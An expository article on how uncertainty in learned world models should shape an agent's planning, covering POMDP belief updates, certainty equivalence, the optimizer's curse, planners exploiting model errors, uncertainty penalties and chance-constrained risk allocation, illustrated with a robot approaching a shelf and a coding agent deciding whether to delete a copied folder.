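# How uncertainty in a learned world model should shape an agent's actions

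## From an uncertain estimate to an action

Planning under uncertainty is the study of how an agent should act when it cannot be sure what state the world is in or what its own actions will do. The agent may be a warehouse robot, an aircraft's collision-avoidance computer or a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools. It relies on a world model, which is the part of the agent that estimates the current state of the environment or predicts the effects of the agent's actions. Engineers once wrote most of these models by hand but now train many of them from data, and a trained model will sometimes be wrong without any outward sign. The rest of the agent therefore has to allow for the model's errors when choosing what to do.

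A robot approaching a shelf must brake early enough to avoid hitting it but late enough to stop within reach. Its camera data give an estimated distance of 1.00 m, with a standard deviation of 0.10 m. If the errors are normally distributed, the true distance is between 0.90 and 1.10 m about two-thirds of the time.

Suppose a coding agent, a language model that runs commands on a computer, copied a folder to another disk early in a task. It is now about to delete the original because it believes the copy succeeded. The command printed no error, but the agent has not checked the other disk. If the copy stopped halfway, deleting the original will destroy the only full version.

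### World model, planner and message

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, split an agent into a state estimator, which keeps a running summary of the current situation, and a policy, which turns that summary into actions. Methods for handling model error differ largely in what information the estimator passes to the policy, or to the planner that computes it.

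The state is the set of facts about the environment that affect what happens next, whether or not the agent can see them. For the robot, these include its speed and its true distance to the shelf. For the coding agent, they include whether each file reached the other disk. An observation is what the agent receives, such as a camera image or the text that a command prints. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for language-model agents. The agent can read the whole conversation log but can see the system's database only through tool calls.

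An agent's observations can mislead it. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in an office building to which a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. Such a robot might be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with a small chance that it is on the fifth. A probability distribution over possible states, given what the agent has observed, is called a belief. A single floor number can't convey this robot's belief, because the fourth and seventh floors are both likely and the fifth is still possible.

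A belief is useful only if its probabilities roughly match how often its claims are true. An agent is calibrated when, for example, about 90% of the claims it makes with 90% confidence are true. Calibration describes many claims together, so one collision does not refute the camera's 0.10 m. It also does not ensure that an agent can tell which of its claims are true. If 98% of all copies succeed, an agent that reports 98% confidence after every copy is perfectly calibrated but cannot pick out the copies that failed.

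### Which uncertainty more data would remove

Researchers commonly sort uncertainty into two kinds. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as randomness that the chosen modelling framework treats as irreducible, and epistemic uncertainty as lack of knowledge about the model, its parameters or the range in which the model holds. More data or a better model can in principle reduce epistemic uncertainty.

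The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. If someone fits a straight line to a curved relationship, some error remains however much data they collect. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof et al., 2025) describes two schools of thought: one would call this error aleatoric because no straight line can remove it, while the other would not, because a curve could.

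Whether more data would reduce the uncertainty also depends on the kind of data. The robot's planner receives the same standard deviation of 0.10 m whether it comes from noise that varies independently between frames or from doubt about whether someone has knocked the camera mount out of line. If it comes from noise, averaging 100 frames reduces it to 0.01 m. But a misaligned mount gives all 100 frames the same offset, so their average is no better than a single frame.

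Young (2026) proves the general point with a small construction in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal chance. All the training data come from one region, where every label is a fair coin flip unrelated to the bit. In a second region the label equals the bit, and the task is to predict a label there. A billion training examples from the first region leave the prediction as uncertain as no examples would, but a single observation from the second region settles it. Young therefore divides uncertainty into chance, ignorance that more of the same data would remove, and ignorance that only data from somewhere else would remove. The coding agent's doubt is of the last kind. It could find out whether this copy finished by listing the files on the other disk, but not by training on another million transcripts of copy commands.

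Young's results also count against a popular way of measuring epistemic uncertainty, which is to train several networks separately and measure how much they disagree. In one training regime he analyses, the disagreement shrinks to zero while the real uncertainty stays the same, so networks that agree may all be unreliable on the same inputs. In another, the disagreement mostly reflects the networks' random initial weights.

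### The ideal: keep a belief, update it, maximise expected utility

In decision theory, the standard way to act on a belief is to choose the action with the highest expected utility. The agent assigns each combination of action and state a utility, a number for how good the result would be. It then averages each action's utility over its belief about the state and takes the action with the highest average. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) states the rule equivalently in terms of minimising losses and traces it to Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage.

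In the folder example, let the invented value of deleting the original be 1 if the copy is complete, because this frees disk space, and −1,000 if it is incomplete. Leaving the original alone has a value of 0. An agent that is 98% sure the copy is complete expects 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −19.02 from deleting, so it should not delete. It would need to be about 99.9% sure. If the agent could first list the other disk's contents, it could delete the original only if the copy is complete. Assuming that the listing is always accurate and subtracts 0.1 from the result, this plan has an expected value of 0.98 − 0.1 = 0.88, which is better than deleting without checking or leaving the original alone.

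Bickford Smith and colleagues also conclude that the decision determines the right measure of uncertainty. The measure is the variance if the penalty is the squared error of a guess, and the entropy if the task is to state probabilities and the penalty is logarithmic. A standard deviation treats 10 cm too near and 10 cm too far alike, but these errors have different consequences for a robot approaching a shelf.

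Most tasks take many steps, and each action changes both the state and what the agent will observe next. The partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, extends the rule to that case. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a set of observations, together with three functions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. O(o | s′, a) is the probability of observing o on arrival. R(s, a) is the reward, which plays the part of utility. After each step the agent updates its belief b by Bayes' rule:

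b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(o | a, b)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. The factor in front of it then gives more weight to states that make the new observation likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. Both the prediction and the reweighting are necessary. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) mention in *Belief-State Engine* that an earlier version of their algorithm left out the prediction and so computed wrong beliefs whenever an action changed the state.

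Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row and a goal in the third. The other three squares look identical. The agent starts with probability 1/3 on each of those three and tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west. At either end of the row, it stays put if it cannot move. Before its next observation, the predicted probabilities of the four squares, from west to east, are 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. The agent does not see the goal, so the third probability drops to zero and the rest scale up, giving 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After it tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, the probabilities are 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent is now fairly sure that it is in the last square, although nothing it has seen distinguishes that square from the first two.

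A correctly computed belief contains everything in the history that bears on the present state, so the agent can forget the rest and plan from the belief alone. The value of a belief is then

V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | a, b) V(b′) ]

where γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. The formula has no separate term for gathering information. Looking at the other disk is an action like any other, and it scores well when the belief it leads to has a higher value. Kaelbling and colleagues show that V is convex, lower in the middle of the range of beliefs, where the agent is unsure, than a straight line between the certain ends would be. That is why paying to find out can be worthwhile.

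### Why the ideal is seldom available

The obvious obstacle is computation. The exact algorithm in the 1998 work became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations, but twenty yes-or-no facts about a computer already give over a million possible states. Faster machines do not help much, because the problem itself is hard. An agent that can see the full state can plan in polynomial time. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that planning is PSPACE-complete when the agent can see only part of the state, and no known method for PSPACE-complete problems avoids exponential time in the worst case.

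*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) describes two reasons that planning is hard when the state is uncertain. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. Planning over beliefs instead of histories avoids this, but a grid fine enough to cover all beliefs grows exponentially with the number of states. The paper gives a condition under which approximate planning takes much less computation. Suppose some rule can guess the state from the current observation alone, and is right with probability at least ρ whatever the state is. Then over roughly log(1/δ)/ρ steps, at least one guess is right with probability 1 − δ, and the planner can use a short recent history plus a distribution over when the last right guess occurred. With δ = 0.01, that is about 9 steps if ρ = 0.5 and about 92 if ρ = 0.05. This length appears in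 the exponent of the running time, so the gain is large only where single observations are fairly informative about the state.

Roboticists mostly settle for approximations that search forward from the current belief. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, point out that doing everything in one search is difficult in practice, because a robot must react many times a second to avoid collisions but plan far ahead to reach a goal and gather information. They give each job its own controller. Their test robot starts without knowing where it is and finds out by bumping into walls.

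The second obstacle is that T and O may be wrong, which would remain a problem even on an infinitely fast computer. Bayes' rule gives the right belief only if T and O are right. Kaelbling and colleagues assume that they are and do not address how to learn the world model. Choosing the best action under a belief is called "Bayes optimal", but Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that an action can be Bayes optimal even when the belief does not match reality.

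*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews what happens when the model is wrong. As data accumulate, the belief generally concentrates on the version of the wrong model nearest the truth, and the width of the belief stops being a reliable guide to the error. More data do not generally help. For example, suppose the robot with the bent camera mount has a model that allows only for frame-to-frame noise, and the mount is out by 0.10 m. After 100 frames of faultless updating, the robot's belief has a standard deviation of 0.01 m but is centred ten standard deviations from the true distance.

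A language-model agent may have no explicit belief. Oh and colleagues speak of an implicit belief carried in the agent's memory. Chattopadhayay and Halder add that a language model can act differently on two histories that justify the same belief, merely because their wording differs. To address this, they use a separate module that does the Bayesian updating and shows the language model only the resulting probabilities. This improved task reward and calibration on a standard toy problem and a simulated network attack. But someone has to give the module its T and O. For the folder, that means knowing how often copies fail without printing an error, and few people who delegate such work know that rate.

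### What can pass downstream instead

If the full ideal can't be achieved, the world model can still give the planner something more informative than a single best estimate. There are five main options.

| Message | The shelf | The folder |
|---|---|---|
| Single estimate | 1.00 m | The copy is complete |
| Distribution | Normal, mean 1.00 m, standard deviation 0.10 m | 98% complete, 2% incomplete |
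| Set | Between 0.80 and 1.20 m | Complete or incomplete |
| Proven error bound | In tested lighting, the estimate is never more than 0.25 m out | The command reports success only if it wrote every file |
| Adjustable caution | 1.00 m, less a margin that an operator sets | Complete, but delete only above a confidence that an operator sets |

A single estimate is the simplest and most common output for a world model to give an agent. Acting on it as if it were the truth is called certainty equivalence. Kaelbling and colleagues accept that acting on the most probable state is sometimes good enough, but call it "not sufficient in general", because a lost agent should look for a landmark and a single estimate does not indicate that the agent is lost.

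The distribution is what expected utility calls for. It also hands on every mistake in the model that produced it, now with decimal places.

A set lists the possibilities without their probabilities, so the planner typically guards against the worst one. The possibilities can be complete models instead of states. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and Probine, 2025) starts from several such models, for example those of experts who disagree, and looks for the single policy whose worst result across all of them is best. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) instead builds the set around a learned model, including every model within a given distance of it. The worst-case value is then a lower bound on the true value, provided that the true model is in the set. Planning for the worst case can make an agent overcautious. In the folder example, the worst case is always that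 the copy failed, so the agent will not delete anything until it has checked.

A proven error bound covers the estimator across a whole range of conditions, whereas a set may cover only the current case. It is also possible to start from the performance required and work back to the error that can be tolerated. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) fixes a policy and a minimum acceptable value, then computes how far the sensor model may drift from the truth before that value is no longer guaranteed. The worst-case value never rises as the permitted drift grows, so the algorithm can find the limit by repeatedly halving the search range, and it can handle tens of thousands of states. The limit gives the people who build or maintain the camera a tolerance to meet.

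Adjustable caution compresses all this into one dial. Jewson's review contains a clean example, a learning rate w that weakens the evidence in Bayes' rule:

new belief ∝ old belief × (probability of the data)ʷ

At w = 1 this is the ordinary rule, and when w is below 1 the belief is wider. For the robot with the bent mount and no prior idea of the distance, w = 0.01 makes 100 frames count as one and restores the standard deviation to 0.10 m. The belief is still centred on the wrong distance, but it no longer rules out the right one. However, someone has to choose w, and they can't work out from the robot's own frames that it should be 0.01. For the coding agent, the natural setting to adjust is a confidence threshold, which helps only if the agent tends to be more confident when it is right. Oh and colleagues found that common confidence measures were often close to chance at predicting whether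 a run would succeed.

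## Acting on the best estimate, and where that fails

Certainty equivalence means acting on the best estimate as if it were the truth. For one important class of problems, this gives the best action, and it can work well even with a model learned from data.

### When the best estimate is enough

Suppose the robot approaching the shelf must choose a distance a to drive, and its penalty is the square of the gap between a and the true distance. With an estimate of 1.00 m and a standard deviation of 0.10 m, the expected penalty is

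0.10² + (1.00 − a)²

The first term is the same whatever the robot does, so the best choice is 1.00 m. It would still be 1.00 m if the standard deviation were 0.01 m or 0.50 m. Greater uncertainty makes the expected result worse but does not change the best choice.

The economists Herbert Simon and Henri Theil extended this result to decisions over many periods. In *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, Theil (1957) showed that under certain conditions the best first action is the one that would be best if every unknown equalled its mean. In *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, Hansen and Sargent (2004) list the conditions: the cost is quadratic, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, and the noise is normally distributed. The agent can then find the best actions as if it knew the future disturbances, and replace those disturbances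 with its forecasts. Noise lowers the agent's expected value by a constant but doesn't change its decision rule.

Engineers use a related result, the separation principle, when the agent has only noisy measurements of the state. They design the best estimator and the best controller separately and then connect them. The estimator is a Kalman filter, which computes the Bayesian belief update exactly for linear systems with normally distributed noise.

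Hansen and Sargent note that Simon and Theil's decision maker knows the model and is unsure only about the noise, whereas an agent with a learned model is unsure about both. In *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) studied a controller designed by fitting a linear model to data and treating it as exact. If the fitted matrices are within a small distance ε of the true ones, the extra cost over the best possible controller is at most a constant times ε². An earlier robust controller, which allows for model error, has a bound proportional to ε. Because ε generally shrinks as 1/√N with N samples, the bound on the extra cost of treating the model as exact shrinks as 1/N.

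The extra penalty grows with roughly the square of the model error because the average penalty is nearly flat around its minimum. Suppose a system has one variable, its next position is g times the current position plus a push plus noise, and the penalty at each step is the position squared plus the push squared. If g is 1, the best controller pushes back with 0.618 times the position. A designer who believes g is 1.1 will choose 0.703, which raises the average penalty by 1.3%. One who believes g is 1.2 will choose 0.794 and raise it by 5.2%, about four times as much for twice the error.

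This holds only when the error, ε, is small. Mania and colleagues note that guaranteeing stability with the certainty-equivalent controller requires a much smaller ε than with the robust controller. They conclude that robustness is important when uncertainty is moderate.

### An optimal controller with no safety margin

How small the model's error must be depends on the system, and no fixed amount is small enough for all systems. A controller that sees the full state is guaranteed to keep the system stable even if the motors are only a little over half as strong as the model assumes. In 1978 John Doyle showed with a counterexample that this guarantee disappears when the controller must estimate the state with a Kalman filter.

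His example has two state variables, one control input and one measurement. Suppose the motor is really m times as strong as the model assumes. The system becomes unstable once m exceeds

1 + 1/(d·f), where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q)

Here σ is the assumed intensity of the disturbances and q is the weight the cost function puts on deviations from the target. Even with an optimal filter and controller, a motor 5.6% too strong destabilises the system when σ and q are both 1, and one 0.01% too strong does so when both are 10,000.

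The filter predicts the effect of every command using the assumed motor strength. If that strength is wrong, the commands cause errors in the estimate, and the controller responds to those errors with further commands. Large values of d and f make both responses stronger. In Doyle's example, assuming a larger disturbance or a lower penalty on control reduces the margin, although some engineers had treated both as informal ways to make designs less sensitive. He concluded that designers must test each system's margin.

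### Losses that jump at a threshold

A squared penalty is unrealistic for the shelf, because only driving too far causes a collision. Suppose instead that the loss is 1 for every centimetre of remaining gap and 100 for a collision. A robot that acts on the best estimate and drives 1.00 m will collide half the time, with an expected loss of 54. Driving 0.83 m gives the lowest expected loss, about 22.

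The best distance now depends on the spread of the estimate. If the standard deviation were 0.05 m instead of 0.10 m, the robot should drive 0.90 m. The planner therefore needs either the spread or a margin derived from it, for example by limiting the probability of collision.

The mean can also be a value that never occurs. The online notes *Certainty equivalence* give an example in which, with one choice of its parameter, a quantity is −1 in 99 cases out of 100 and 99 in the remaining case, so its mean is 0. The action that would be best at 0 has an expected cost of 2.96, compared with 1 for the best action. Using the most probable value instead does not solve the problem in general, as the folder example showed.

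### The optimizer's curse

An agent can also overestimate the value of the action it chooses, even when each of its estimates is correct on average. Suppose it has ten possible actions, all with a true value of 0, and estimates each value with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. If it picks the action with the highest estimate, it expects a value of 1.54 on average but gets 0. With 100 equally good actions the average overestimate is 2.51, and with 1,000 it is 3.24.

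James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. They illustrated it with three options, but an error in their simulation understated the effect. *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the right figures. When the three options are equally good, the agent overrates its choice by 0.85 standard deviations. When their true values are one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best option 73% of the time but still overrates its choice by 0.54, compared with 0.22 in the original paper. The overestimate falls to 0.07 only when the values are three standard deviations apart.

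The usual remedy is Bayesian. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler and a similar article published a year later both used hierarchical analysis, which estimates how much the options' true values vary and moves each estimate towards the average, further when those values vary less. In the example with ten actions, the true values do not vary, so every estimate should move all the way to 0. If the true values had a standard deviation of 1, the same as the errors, each estimate should move halfway. The winner's raw estimate would then average 2.18 and its adjusted estimate 1.09, which is also its average true value.

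This adjustment can change which option ranks first. If the true values have mean 0 and variance 1, an estimate of 2.0 with an error variance of 3 shrinks to 0.5, while an estimate of 1.2 with an error variance of 0.2 shrinks to 1.0, so the agent should take the second option. An agent that maximises expected utility under a correct belief has already made this adjustment. The curse affects agents that compare raw estimates, which are what a learned model usually supplies.

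### Planners that search a learned model

A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A robot that plans with such a model compares far more than ten options. A common planner, the cross-entropy method, draws a few hundred random action sequences and uses the model to predict where each one leads. It keeps the best tenth, draws new sequences that resemble them, and repeats. With 300 sequences per round and 30 rounds, it scores 9,000 plans.

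Every round of the search favours good plans, but also plans that the model overrates. Pham and Bera (2026) warn in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* that the search repeatedly concentrates on action sequences that the model's error makes look better than they are. Researchers call this model exploitation.

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how further planning affects success by executing the planner's current plan after every round. In one simulated task, an agent must pass through a door in a wall. The planner uses DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the visual features of future camera images. The plans worked 56% of the time after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling throughout the standard 30 rounds. At round 10, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two plans carried over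 to their true costs. At round 20 only 44% did, so the planner was selecting mostly on model error.

This failure is common but not universal. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the figure was at most 8%.

The model's predictions did little to identify failing plans. On the door task, predicted cost distinguished failing plans from working ones about as well as chance. All but one of the failing plans had a predicted end state as close to the training data as a real image would be. Tian and colleagues traced the failures to a labelling mistake. In the training images the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions record only one. The model's error on held-out data looked normal, presumably because those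 data contained the same mistake. The search found plans that relied on this mistake and used actions that were too large.

A different kind of planner starts from a plan and adjusts it step by step in whichever direction most reduces the predicted cost. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, tested one on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The true error, measured as the distance from the planner's current subgoal, fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps but had risen to 23.4 after 90. Meanwhile, the gap between predicted and true error grew from 8.6 to 16.7. The paper explains this by writing the predicted cost as the true cost minus the model's optimism, which is the amount by which it underestimates the cost. A step can therefore lower the predicted cost by raising the optimism, without lowering the true cost.

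Choosing among a fixed set of plans is less demanding, because any error that all the plans share cancels out. The same model's rankings had a correlation of 0.41 with real results for action sequences recorded in the training data, but −0.03 for plans from the long search. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a second network to propose plans like those in the recorded data and used the world model only to choose among them. Picking from 100 such proposals gave a true error of 20.2, lower than the step-by-step search reached at any length they tested.

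Model error does not explain every failure, though. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) reran three published world models with a different planner but the same cost function and computing budget. The models take actions in blocks of five. The original planner sampled all five independently, while the new one sampled one action and repeated it throughout the block. Failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes, so at least 74 of the original failures (about 55%) were avoidable without changing the model.

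The same change worsened results for a planner that executes the single best-scoring plan instead of an average of the best plans. On a block-pushing task, successes fell from 52 to 34 out of 96. In 24 of these tasks that Yin and colleagues examined closely, the cost reached was four times the cost predicted. About 35% of the planned moves were outside the range of the training data, compared with 0.7% for the averaging planner. Averaging probably lets some errors in individual plans cancel, whereas choosing the single best-scoring plan exposes the agent to the full optimizer's curse.

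Observing the result and replanning also limits the damage from a bad plan. On the door task, the released settings stop each search after 10 rounds and let the agent plan again from where it ends up. With these settings, the standard planner succeeded by its second plan 88% of the time. Replanning helps only if the first plan's mistakes are reversible.

### Ensembles and penalties for uncertain predictions

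Researchers developed the standard correction between 2018 and 2020. PETS, published by Kurtland Chua and colleagues in 2018, trains several networks on resampled versions of the same data and scores each candidate plan across all of them. Each network predicts a distribution whose width represents noise in the environment, while disagreement between the networks represents a lack of data. A plan that depends on one network's mistake scores well only under that network, so its average score is worse.

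Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, added an explicit penalty. They studied offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and cannot gather more. Their method replaces the reward r for taking action a in state s with

r(s, a) − λ·u(s, a)

where u estimates the model's error and λ sets the price of uncertainty. Suppose one route has a predicted reward of 12 and an uncertainty of 3, and another has a reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 0.5. The agent takes the first route if λ is below 0.8 and the second if it is above.

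The penalty has a theoretical justification. A model overestimates a policy's return when the next states it predicts are more valuable than the ones that would really follow. The total overestimate is the discount factor γ times the sum of these differences in value along the predicted run. If some constant c times u is at least as large as every difference, setting λ = γc makes the penalised return a lower bound on the true return. The agent can safely maximise that bound, because exploiting the model's errors can't raise it above what the policy will really earn.

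In practice the bound is hard to use. If we know only the maximum size of the rewards, the theory sets λ at γ/(1 − γ) times that maximum. With γ = 0.99 this is 99 times the largest reward, so an error of only 0.01 gives a penalty almost as large as that reward. Yu and colleagues also had no proven bound on the model's error and estimated u from the variance their networks predicted. The method is therefore a rule of thumb, and users have to tune λ.

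Penalties of this form remain common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, presents r − λu as the generic approach and says that u is typically the disagreement within an ensemble. But Young's warning that networks can agree and still be wrong applies here. Tian and colleagues compared several remedies on the door task, all without replanning:

| Method | Plans that worked |
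|---|---|
| Standard search, 30 rounds | 39% |
| Actions limited to the range of the training data | 52% |
| Search stopped early | 56% |
| Penalty on disagreement among five networks | 61% |
| Penalty on mismatch between actions and predicted states | 76% |
| Standard search, model retrained on corrected labels | 82% |

The ensemble helped, but it probably could not remove an error that all five networks had learned from the same wrong labels. A penalty based on what Tian and colleagues call a round-trip check worked better. A small extra network estimates the agent's total movement between two consecutive predicted states. If this differs from the movement in the plan, the plan's predicted cost goes up. The check has the same form as r − λu but measures inconsistency within a prediction instead of disagreement between models. It did not significantly help the planners that had rarely lost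 a solved problem, and in one of those cases success fell from 67% to 52%.

A stricter approach keeps the planner inside the region where the model's error has a known bound. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, did this for models of a quadrotor and a robot arm. They found that when the planner used the same learned dynamics but ignored the bound, the robot could fail to follow the plan and become unsafe. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, apply calibrated error bounds to models that predict from camera images.

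Caution can also prevent an agent from finding a better action. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two levers. The first pays out half the time, and the recorded data contain only pulls of that lever. An ensemble of networks disagrees about ten times as much about the second lever as about the first, so a large enough penalty on disagreement makes the agent pull the first lever forever, even if the second pays more. Without the penalty, an agent can treat the networks as a set of possible worlds and maximise its average return across them. It then tries the second lever briefly and keeps to whichever is better.

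Ni and colleagues built a full algorithm on this principle and tested it on 33 datasets. Overall it matched the leading cautious methods, and on realistic tasks it did best where the recorded behaviour was poor. The algorithm still uses disagreement between networks, but to decide when to end a simulated run early rather than to reduce the reward. The approach is suitable only when a few bad trials would do little harm. Pulling the wrong lever is a minor mistake, but a robot should not test an uncertain braking distance by driving at the shelf, because it might hit it.

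## Planning with a limit on the probability of failure

A penalty on uncertain predictions makes an agent more cautious, but you can't tell from the penalty's weight, λ, how often the agent will fail. A chance constraint directly requires the probability of a specified failure to stay below a chosen limit, and the planner looks for the best plan by its objective that meets this requirement. In *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) imagine a small automated aircraft whose passenger wants to fly from Provincetown to Bedford within 30 minutes, via a scenic area. The passenger accepts at most a 0.001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone.

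### From a spread to a safety margin

The planner first works out how uncertain the state will be at each future step. Suppose that the next state is Ax + Bu + w, where x is the current state, u is the action and w is a random disturbance, and that all the errors are normally distributed. The covariance matrix Σ holds the variance of each state variable and the covariance of each pair. One step later it is

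Σ′ = AΣAᵀ + W

where W is the covariance of the disturbance. The term AΣAᵀ carries the present uncertainty forward and W adds the new. For example, let a robot's position have a standard deviation of 0.10 m and its speed one of 0.05 m per second. Even without disturbances, the error in speed pushes the position further off every second. The standard deviation of the position is 0.11 m after one second and 0.51 m after ten.

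The action does not appear in this formula, so the planner can compute the spread at every step before choosing a path. Feedback reduces the spread. If each step adds a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.02 m and nothing corrects it, the standard deviation of the robot's position reaches 0.20 m after 100 steps. If the robot measures its deviation from the planned path and corrects half of it at every step, the standard deviation levels off at about 0.023 m. With this feedback, A + BK replaces A in the formula, where K sets the strength of the correction. A large correction may exceed what the motors can deliver, so Ono and colleagues reserve part of the permitted risk for that event.

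The planner then turns the probability limit δ into a distance. For a flat obstacle, only the spread at right angles to its surface matters. The average path must stay at least

z · √(hᵀΣh)

from the surface. Here h is a unit vector at right angles to the surface, the square root is the standard deviation in that direction, and z is the number of standard deviations that a normal error exceeds with probability δ. For δ = 1%, z is 2.33. The robot approaching the shelf, with its standard deviation of 0.10 m, therefore needs a margin of 0.233 m and should drive at most 0.767 m.

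The last step is to enlarge every obstacle by its margin and optimise the average path as if there were no uncertainty.

A large enough collision loss can give the same distance, but any given loss does so for only one standard deviation. With the earlier loss of 100, the robot's best distance leads to a collision 4.5% of the time. Raising the loss to about 370 lowers this to 1%. At that higher loss, the probability of a collision is 0.5% if the standard deviation is 0.05 m and 2.2% if it is 0.20 m.

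Ono and colleagues saw this in simulation when they placed an obstacle at random and gave a planner a fixed penalty for hitting it. With the smallest penalty they tried, the planner typically went straight through the obstacle because the benefit of a shorter path outweighed the penalty. Even when the penalty stayed the same, the probability of failure varied widely with the obstacle's position. They accept that a penalty works better when the user cares mainly about how bad a failure would be, rather than how likely it is.

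### Dividing the risk among many steps

A limit on the whole journey is harder to handle than a limit on one step, because the exact probability of failing at least once has no simple formula. Planners usually rely on Boole's inequality, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the robot reaches the shelf in twenty steps and the total probability of collision may be at most 1%, each step can be allowed a probability of 0.05%. The margin at every step is then 0.329 m instead of 0.233 m, if the standard deviation stays at 0.10 m.

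Adding up the failure probabilities of the steps overstates the risk by an amount that depends on how the failures are related. If twenty possible failures are independent and each has a probability of 0.05%, the chance of at least one is 0.995%, just under the 1% limit. But if one error causes all of them, the chance is only 0.05%, a twentieth of the limit. This happens when a robot measures the distance once and then drives, because its estimate is equally wrong at every step.

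An equal split also wastes some of the allowed risk on early steps, when the robot is nearly a metre from the shelf and has almost no chance of hitting it. If the robot advances in equal moves, a better division allots 0.69% to the last step, 0.23% to the one before and less than 0.1% to the other eighteen combined. This reduces the final margin to 0.246 m, recovering most of the distance lost to the equal split.

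Ono and Williams introduced this idea, called risk allocation, in 2008. Ono and colleagues illustrate it with a racing driver whose probability of hitting a wall must be at most 0.1%. Driving close to the wall shortens the route at a corner but gains nothing on a straight, so the driver should leave a narrow margin at the corner and a wide one elsewhere.

One way to find a good allocation of risk is to start with any safe plan, move unused risk from steps below their limits to steps at their limits, replan and repeat. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) points out that this requires an initial plan that meets every step's limit. Its own method can start from a plan that exceeds some of the limits, and gives the unused risk to the steps that exceed them.

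The planner can also optimise the path and the allocation together. For limits below 50%, the margin is a convex function of the risk, so each equal reduction in risk adds more distance to the margin than the last. If the permitted region is also convex, a standard solver finds the best combination. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for High-DOF Robots in Uncertain Environments* (2023) explains that this approach makes each optimisation more complex but avoids the computationally intensive outer loop.

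Obstacles make the planning problem non-convex, because a vehicle can pass on either side of an obstacle but not through it. Blackmore, Ono and Williams (2011), in *Chance-Constrained Optimal Path Planning With Obstacles*, handle this with a branch-and-bound search. Each branch fixes which side of each obstacle the vehicle must be on, which leaves a convex problem. The search drops a branch once its best possible objective value is worse than that of a plan already found.

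Ono and colleagues measured how much risk allocation helps in planning a ten-step path around a randomly placed obstacle, with a 1% limit on the probability of failure. They averaged the results over 100 obstacle placements and estimated each plan's true failure probability from a million simulated runs.

| Method | Probability of failure | Cost of the path | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.02% | 0.726 | 0.4 s |
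| Optimised allocation, no feedback | 0.95% | 0.672 | 25 s |
| Optimised allocation, with feedback | 0.96% | 0.666 | 55 s |
| Plan fitted to 100 random samples | 12.4% | 0.635 | 42 s |

The equal split used only about 2% of the permitted risk. Optimising the allocation with feedback reduced the objective being minimised by 8% on average, but planning took about 130 times as long.

The last method replaces the probability distribution with 100 randomly sampled disturbances and looks for the best path that fails on no more than 1% of them. Its plans failed twelve times as often as permitted. This resembles the optimizer's curse, since the search tends to select paths that happen to work on those samples. More samples would help, but with 300 the planner took over an hour on a single problem.

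### Knowing only the mean and the variance

All these margins depend on the assumed distribution. The robot with the bent camera mount computes a 1% margin of only 0.023 m after 100 frames, so it will almost certainly hit the shelf if its estimate is 0.10 m too long.

Distributionally robust planning guards against a wrong distribution by requiring the plan to meet the limit under every distribution in some set. An old and very cautious choice is the set of all distributions with a given mean and variance. Cantelli's inequality then gives the margin as

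σ · √((1 − δ)/δ)

where σ is the standard deviation. At δ = 1% this is 9.95 standard deviations, or 0.995 m for the shelf, for a single step. A robot that believes the shelf is 1.00 m away may drive 5 mm. If twenty steps share the 1% equally, each needs 4.47 m, and the robot can't start.

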